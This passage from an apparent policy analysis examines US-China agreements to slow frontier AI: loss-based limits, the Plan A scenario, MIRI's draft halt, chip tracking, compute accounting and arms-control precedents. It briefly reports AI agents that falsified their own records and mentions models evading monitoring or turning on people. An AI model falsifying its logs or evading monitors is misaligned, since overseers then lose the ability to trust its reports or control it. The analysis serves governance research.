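Second, Kaplan says a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)). Third, he says a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

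He would keep loss as one measure, alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build the next one.

The two men disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed the omission of later stages as a weakness of his measure, and he never proposed using it alone. He also conceded that labs' figures are hard to compare because they use different test texts and training data, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. As loss nears its minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in ability, so a limit would have to be increasingly precise.

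Kaplan's figures are good evidence against a limit based only on loss. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. He quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who still thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

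Pachocki did not say what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would check, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted. Any limit would also have to cover unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three such models that Anthropic built between August and November, and the last was well ahead of Fable 5.2.

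OpenAI's two texts don't mention Chinese developers. Outsiders can test China's open-weight models directly, although a company may publish only the finished model, not the pretrained version that the loss was measured on. American models would be harder for Beijing to test because their makers keep the weights secret.

### Verified limits: Plan A

A verified limit would bind both countries from the start, with inspectors or devices to check that each complied. The most detailed example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

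In the Plan A scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2028 or 2029, after several alarming new models convince an American president that the situation is out of control. China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so it benefits from an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that the other government can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

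In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone stops training new models while they set this up, but can go on using the ones they have. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the scenario calls total research transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and nearly all their other research. If one country dislikes what another's company is doing, the countries discuss it and may agree to ban it.

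Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep their weights secret. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains that leaked weights would help secret projects and people who want to misuse AI. In the scenario, if nobody slows down, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts, so a secret project that obtained expert-level weights would be dangerous almost at once.

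From the early 2030s the two countries together raise a common ceiling on AI capability. Existing companies still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. In the mid-2030s the countries pause again when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work out how to align smarter ones.

The economy meanwhile grows so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live well on a dividend from AI. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AI systems are aligned, people let them make the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause continues.

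The US would give up its lead and its research secrets in exchange for time and assurance that China was not racing. China would give up its secrecy and any chance of winning outright, but it would get American methods and a guarantee against being left behind. American AI companies would lose the most power, and the scenario predicts that they would strongly oppose the plan.

The agreement would also create a new danger, because companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, both countries could race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. To address this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country's army could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese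 sites, and China would destroy its chips before they arrived. The US would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia before Chinese forces could seize them.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a valuable, undefended target invites attack, and that a false alarm could lead a government to destroy its own chips for nothing. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests as countries. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if the destruction and monitoring are reliable and secret projects are a serious threat, and that building fewer would otherwise be safer. A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, prefers to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve slowly,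 and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

Another weakness is how the two countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and a frantic worldwide argument follows about whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for resolving such arguments short of destroying the data centres. Kokotajlo imagines an arrangement closer to the wartime alliance between the US and the Soviet Union than to a treaty with fixed rules, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. That might work while both governments feared AI more than each other, but otherwise a written procedure would matter a great deal.

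In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that publishing research was a mistake because someone might find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted restrictions like those on military radar research, with Chinese and American officials posted in each other's labs. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he would consider them if governments were willing. Another commenter noted that under this scheme both governments would learn of an efficient method, and either could then use it in secret.

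Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. According to Lawfare, he later revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt the plan.

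### A halt: the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would stop progress towards superintelligence. Its first limit is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Many models near the frontier at the time were only slightly above the 10²⁴ threshold, with DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

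The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the limit is about a fiftieth of the number the US now lets a Chinese company rent at one foreign data centre without a licence. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for training a forbidden model.

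These limits would fail if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, training a model as good as R1 would take only about 4 × 10²³ operations by early 2027, well under the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues point out that a single invention can save far more compute than an average year of progress. The Transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

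The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to monitor. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress, since better algorithms would allow it to continue even if compute were limited. They answer the objection that such controls could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. This answer compares the halt with a successful attempt to build superintelligence, but doesn't address the risk that a government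 would keep its new powers over researchers long after the danger had passed.

Both countries would give up most of the growth they expect from better AI, and the US would also give up its lead. In return, neither would have to fear that the other's AI would overpower it or escape control. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to accept this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement as political support grows.

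Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, or even act to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think these measures are necessary because a halt by the US and China alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

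### How the two plans differ

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a decade, or longer if alignment is unsolved | As long as necessary, potentially decades |
| What resumes, and when | Training under a rising common ceiling, from the early 2030s | Work towards superintelligence, once it can proceed safely |
| AI research | Companies publish nearly all of it | Members ban work that leads towards superintelligence |
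| Who decides | Each government regulates its own companies, and the two raise the ceiling together | An Executive Council, at first only the US and China |
| Other countries | Observers who share the benefits | Members, or targets of export controls and sanctions |

Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They don't trust AI systems to do this research, because early ones may be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to help honestly. Governments might add other conditions for lifting the halt, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

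Plan A depends on that help. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish the work in a decade, but thinks huge numbers of aligned AI researchers might do it within a few years. He and his colleagues also worry that no agreement lasts forever, and would rather use the time while they have it. They call a long halt Plan S, and consider it a serious alternative that might even be better. They would choose it if they expected the agreement to hold and thought more capable AI would add danger without helping safety much.

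Plan A has companies publish new ideas, so that no one gains much by making a discovery and everyone can see what the others are doing. The MIRI draft instead bans research into such ideas, because any idea that reduces the compute needed also makes the limits easier to evade. Publishing is riskier than a ban if superintelligence can be built with little compute, but less risky if governments would abuse the ban or continue the research in secret.

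### Which other countries would have to join

Any limit on chips needs the cooperation of the countries that make chips or the machines used to produce them. Besides the US and China, those are mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Astral Codex Ten calls them "client states kept on very short leashes" and expects them to cooperate with little trouble. Friedman thinks this kind of confidence depends on assuming away a whole set of political conflicts. The US is still negotiating over ASML's sales to China after years of pressure, which suggests that he has a point.

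Countries that host data centres matter too. IFP notes that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, an agreement limited to sites in the US and China would not have covered the training of the strongest Chinese model of the summer. The November rental rule singles out Thailand, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which would be obvious early members.

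Other countries have some leverage, though less than the US and China. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. It proposes that middle-sized countries pool their data, computing facilities and investment to build frontier models together. Such a project could give them a say in an agreement between the US and China, because a limit that left it out would not hold for long. It would also add another competitor that the agreement would have to slow down.

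Smaller countries could contribute without building frontier models. Their AI institutes could help write the guidelines and test monitoring equipment, as IFP recommends, and they could offer auditors whom both Washington and Beijing might accept. Plan A would give them data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the new wealth in exchange for following rules they had little power to change.

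## How could each country check that the other keeps an agreement?

Neither the US nor China would take the other's word that it had slowed its research, so an agreement would need a way for each to verify that the other was complying. Most proposals start with AI chips, because they are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres hold the chips their owners report, look for undeclared sites, and work out what the chips are computing without learning trade secrets.

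### Finding the chips

New chips are relatively easy to track, because so few companies make them that inspectors at a handful of plants could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think this would work even under a very strict agreement, because governments could halt production at any factory inspectors couldn't track.

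They leave open how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, doesn't publish what share of its chips work, so outsiders can't calculate its output from the number of wafers it processes. A factory that made 60,000 chips and reported that 30% of them worked, when 40% did, could hide 6,000 working chips, a quarter of its real output. Inspectors would have to count working chips on the testing line, inside one of China's most sensitive plants.

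Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates who owns them from sales volumes, company accounts, capital spending and Epoch's own study of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents, which count a chip more powerful than Nvidia's H100 as more than one. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

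Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house the chips for only 15% of the world's total, although it looked only for the largest sites. Many developers also rent their chips, so the owner may not be the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers, all American-owned.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages a third of that, to allow for idle time and delays, it performs about 10²² operations a year, and a million perform about 10²⁸. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ each to train, so the million untraced chips could supply more than 100 such training runs a year. In practice, nobody could use them all together, because they are scattered among many owners, most of them probably honest. But 10,000 of them in one government's hands would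 be enough for one such run a year.

In a race, a hidden stock of chips would matter less each year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, a stock big enough for 100 frontier runs today would be enough for about five after two years and about one after three years. A pause would stop this growth, but better algorithms would still get more out of the same chips, so a stock too small to worry about when the agreement began could become dangerous later.

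The accounts themselves contain mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). This had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, about the same number that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can trace. A critique of Plan A on the site Algorism argues more generally that someone still has to judge whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project.

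Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they could demand confidential sales records from Nvidia and TSMC. But those records show only where a chip was first sold. Epoch cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

### Confirming what a declared data centre holds

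Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They think this kind of access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Inspectors can still be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors say the defendants shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who shows them around, test whether the equipment runs, and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

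Their paper lists ten checks on exported chips that could be in place within about a year. An auditor could direct a live video tour of the site, which costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate video. An exporter could ask a buyer to send back a particular chip at short notice, which a buyer who no longer had it would struggle to do. Timed signals, like those the Chip Security Act might require, could show roughly where each chip is. Avellar and Grunewald would use the signals all the time, ask for a video tour if something looked wrong, and save visits for the most suspicious cases.

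Signals work only when a chip is switched on, so they provide little information about chips in warehouses or in transit. They also depend on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and they think chips need better protection against this.

There are also too few inspectors. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald don't think even that would be enough to enforce existing controls. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, which it doesn't do now. The checks they propose are aimed at smugglers and dishonest companies. They would be weaker against a government cheating on a treaty, which would have far more money and could control who met the inspectors.

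### Checking what the chips are doing

To check a limit on research, inspectors need a claim they can test. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives three examples. A data centre might claim that it is only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model helping with its research has passed certain tests, or that its training follows agreed code and data. A country would need to check the second claim if its rival had agreed to Amodei's waiting period. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

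Scher and Thiergart's main method is compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do, and inspectors check enough of the record to be sure that the unexplained hours could not add up to a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2.8 million of them at full speed. To rule out such a run, the site would have to account for about 97% of its chip-hours.

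Inspectors would need to rerun only a random sample of the jobs. If 3% of the entries were false and a rerun always exposed a false entry, rerunning 100 jobs would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a country could hide a violation in 0.3% of the entries, and inspectors would need about 1,000 reruns for the same chance.

The reruns would have to take place on computers that both countries trusted not to leak the code, the data or the model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial solution, a device that taps the network cables of a group of chips and keeps evidence of what went in and out for both sides to check later. The design is schematic, and the device wouldn't help find undeclared chips.

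A cruder method needs no access to anyone's code. Inspectors could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. A group could still run a model and send out the text it writes, since even 10,000 words a second is well under a megabyte a second. But groups that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, and one full update to a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, and training takes many thousands of updates.

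Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes for this. But developers are learning to train models across distant sites with less communication, which would weaken the limit. The 128 chips could also train a smaller model on their own. At a third of full speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, slightly more than MIRI's draft agreement would allow in one training run.

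Better devices would allow finer distinctions. One idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with what the owner declared, without revealing the contents. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some Nvidia chips can already test a model's abilities while keeping the model secret and running only code that both sides have approved, but they might not withstand a determined intelligence service.

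Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and that still seems true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that don't yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a system that rival states could add to their existing data centres, but presents it as a working draft and asks engineers and diplomats to point out mistakes.

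Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western scholars, also found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (late November 2026) that the methods vary in maturity. They want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust, since neither would accept a device that only the other had designed. IFP wants CAISI to lead a group of companies that would build test equipment and one fully verifiable data centre, and run prize competitions. Most of its other verification proposals also involve starting something new, which suggests how little exists.

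### Searching for hidden sites

If every new chip went into monitored sites, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Their success would depend on how small a site they need to find. Satellites can pick out large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on buildings many times that size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

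The comparison covers eight proposals for AI agreements. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, one would ban those above 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft would ban those above 10²⁴. For each limit, the table shows how many chips someone would need to break it in a year, if the chips ran at a third of full speed, and how easily outsiders could spot a site of that size.

| Ban on runs above | H100-equivalents needed to break it in a year | Visibility of a site that size |
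|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | About 95,000 | Clear in satellite images, and difficult to conceal |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 950 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 95 | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A stricter limit is therefore harder to enforce, and falling compute requirements push governments towards stricter limits. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, but so do millions of ordinary businesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

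These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They relied on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably find more. IFP wants American agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its cooperation, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

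### How far to trust Plan A's estimates

The AI Futures Project estimates in Plan A that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. It puts the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, and says monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology would take one to two years to get ready. China could still hide 1.5% of its chips, but those chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

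The cost looks affordable next to the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on AI in 2025, but it is many times the budget of the bureau that enforces American chip controls, so governments would have to treat it as a major programme. The estimate comes from the plan's supporters, and nobody has yet built such a system to compare it with.

The estimate of 98.5% coverage is harder to accept. Epoch has traced 78% of the world's chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could raise that to about 95%. Access to company records might close much of the remaining gap, but nobody has shown that this would be enough to reach 98.5%. Even at 98.5%, about 17,000 of the roughly 1.1 million chips that Epoch counts in China would remain untraced, enough for almost two training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year.

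The claim about a decade depends on how much larger the monitored projects are. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has 200 million and uses half of them for research, or 200 times as many as the secret project has. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the secret project would need about 14 years to do what the others could do in one.

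This leaves out what the secret project could learn from everyone else. Under Plan A, companies publish nearly all their research, so a hidden laboratory could use their new methods without discovering them itself. To limit this, the group proposes slowing the discovery of better algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through more compute, which a hidden laboratory can't copy. That would help only if the agreement could slow such discoveries. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

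The preparation time is believable for a simple system. Plan A starts by stopping all new training, and inspectors could check that fairly soon using cameras and slow network links. Once training resumed, they would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work without seeing secrets, and most of the tools for that still need years of research. If governments start preparing only when they are frightened enough to sign, they will have to either wait or let in far more inspectors than they would like.

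### Checking research itself

An agreement that limited only compute would leave people free to discover ways of doing more with it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how inspectors could check a ban on such work. It cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight chips can do that much computing in about four days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring, so a good deal of important research would fit under its limit.

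However, many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas work, and more chips are easier to detect. A commenter on *AI 2040* guessed that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale compute. If that is right, controlling chips would control most of this progress, but if the share is much lower, a ban would depend on watching people.

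Any of the thousands of people with the skills for such work could report a secret project. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to detect one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for the families of whistleblowers who report on their own government.

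Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, and member countries can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever demanded one, so it is hard to know how well these inspections would work in a dispute between the US and China. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agreement could place auditors in AI companies in the same way. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and the AI Futures Project expects them to help rule out covert projects by 2040, but scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

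Automation would weaken all of these methods. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, but Scher points out that it will need only chips once AI can do the research. A project with five human staff has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 500. Its AI researchers can be copied as needed and will not defect unless someone has trained them to report violations. Running models also takes fewer chips than training them, which makes such a project easier to hide.

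Automated research on monitored chips is easier to check than human research, because an AI system's thinking happens on the chips and much of its work passes through them as text and code. Software could scan this for forbidden research and show human inspectors only the suspicious parts. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of AI systems than of scientists. But users can disguise their requests, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Agents can also falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did in July, so inspectors would want their own copy of the network traffic as well as the company's logs.

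AI tools could also review a company's code and flag a new training method to inspectors without revealing what it was. Inspectors would have to ensure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the tools. These reviews may be most useful at the large monitored data centres. A hidden laboratory that found a better method would probably want far more chips to exploit it, and if it tried to use monitored ones, reviewers might notice a method that nobody had published or declared. Reviewers could also test finished models for improvements that the declared compute and methods did not explain. Neither check would catch a laboratory that did all its training on hidden chips.

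Scher guesses that making such research illegal would by itself cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10% of today's level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on both governments wanting to enforce the ban. A government running its own secret project would protect the people involved, and the remaining effort might be concentrated in that project. Scher also warns that governments could use the powers needed to monitor researchers for political repression.

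His analysis concerns a ban on all training, and a speed limit could be harder to check. Inspectors enforcing a ban need only recognise training, but if a company may continue its research at a slower pace, they have to judge which experiments count, how much AI contributed and whether the company is cheating by small amounts. People inside the company, with access to its plans and results, could judge this far better than a device on a network cable.

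### Openness against security

Inspectors would have much less to do if companies published their research. Under Plan A's total research transparency, outsiders such as competitors and foreign scientists could spot violations, and could even run a company's experiments themselves. Evaluators can learn much less now, according to a Planned Obsolescence article by a METR employee who worked on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify every question to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta by linking it to a specific risk, and could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. It relied on the companies' own answers, which lawyers and press officers reviewed and the companies could redact.

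The METR employee thinks full transparency would make it "almost trivial" to check whether companies were following a rule, but acknowledges that it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. She thinks governments are more likely to settle for outside auditors with deeper access than they have today. Her argument applies only to declared sites. The people running a hidden site would not publish their research, and they could use the methods others published to do more with each chip.

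Neither country can check work that the other keeps secret. But inspectors who see enough to verify a training run may also learn how to copy it, and a device that records all of a data centre's traffic would be an obvious target for spies. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under MIRI's draft could leak sensitive information. The US would have more to lose from such leaks while its methods are ahead.

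Some measures improve both security and verification. A slow network link that stops a group of chips from joining a large training run also makes it harder to steal a model. At one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 terabytes) would take a month of uninterrupted transfer. Plan A would make the links so slow that copying it would take decades. Exact records of where chips are and who can access them would also help both to prevent theft and to satisfy inspectors. An American or Chinese company could adopt these measures now for its own protection, which would make its data centres easier to verify if the two governments ever signed an agreement.

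## Under what conditions would an agreement last?

An agreement will last only if each government prefers keeping it to breaking it, even if inspectors can confirm compliance. Rival powers have occasionally kept such agreements, mostly when checking compliance was easy or revealed little else about either side.

### What earlier agreements relied on

Two rivals that both arm less can keep the same balance of power and save money, yet they rarely agree to do it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a country can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned. For some weapons, no level of openness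 meets both conditions.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit on bombers would have needed inspectors inside the factories. Britain resisted such inspections, partly for fear that France would discover how weak British defences were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

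The United States and the Soviet Union had similar trouble. Talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but comparable talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites couldn't follow the intermediate-range missiles that both sides carried on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the US demanded inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it couldn't safely let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type and reveal nothing about other missiles. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

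Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the regime's fear for its survival, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the US invaded in 2003. Washington or Beijing could likewise refuse to open a laboratory to inspectors for reasons other than cheating.

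The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard example of success outside arms control. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), almost every country joined and none has withdrawn. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that some environmental treaties work because their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply. An earlier ozone convention had committed its members only to research, and the binding limits followed two years later. The ozone layer thinned slowly and steadily, so governments could study the problem before acting. AI is developing much faster, so Finke would reverse the order, imposing limits at once and settling later what would justify relaxing them.

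The superpowers also had a motive besides safety. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war. The US and China might also want to keep other countries out of the race, which would give them another reason to stick to an agreement, though other countries wouldn't welcome that motive.

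Frontier AI resembles battleships in that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and takes months to build, but it resembles aircraft in that the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware, but this would not slow research. A pacing agreement would still have to solve the inspection problem, and the most encouraging precedent is the missile-factory sensor, which let inspectors check one fact while revealing little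 else.

### The agreement game

Gan asks whether each country would find it worthwhile to pay for monitoring and keep its word if the two solved the secrecy problem. The analysis uses the model in which a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Under the agreement, both countries halt work on more capable AI and continue safety research. Each government faces four possible outcomes, which Gan values as follows.

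| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time (a breakout) | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep the pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while its rival breaks out | S | 0.6 |

Gan builds these values from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country. Full strategic control over the future is worth 4, and the two countries split that value evenly unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

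The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times per month that inspectors would catch a country that was cheating. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly decides whether to comply. A country can respond to its rival's cheating only if it discovers it within a limited time, the response window (w). If it does, it restarts its own research and both end up racing, so the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the country that was cheated does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

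Monitoring has to be good enough to deter. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), so complying is the better choice when e^(−mw) × (T − R) is no more than C − R. Solving for m gives:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's values, it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings a month.

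Monitoring also has to be cheap enough that both countries will sign. If each unit costs a country η (eta), keeping the pause is worth C − ηm, which must be at least as much as the race it replaces:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if deterrence requires no more findings a month than that. The required rate equals this maximum when the window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

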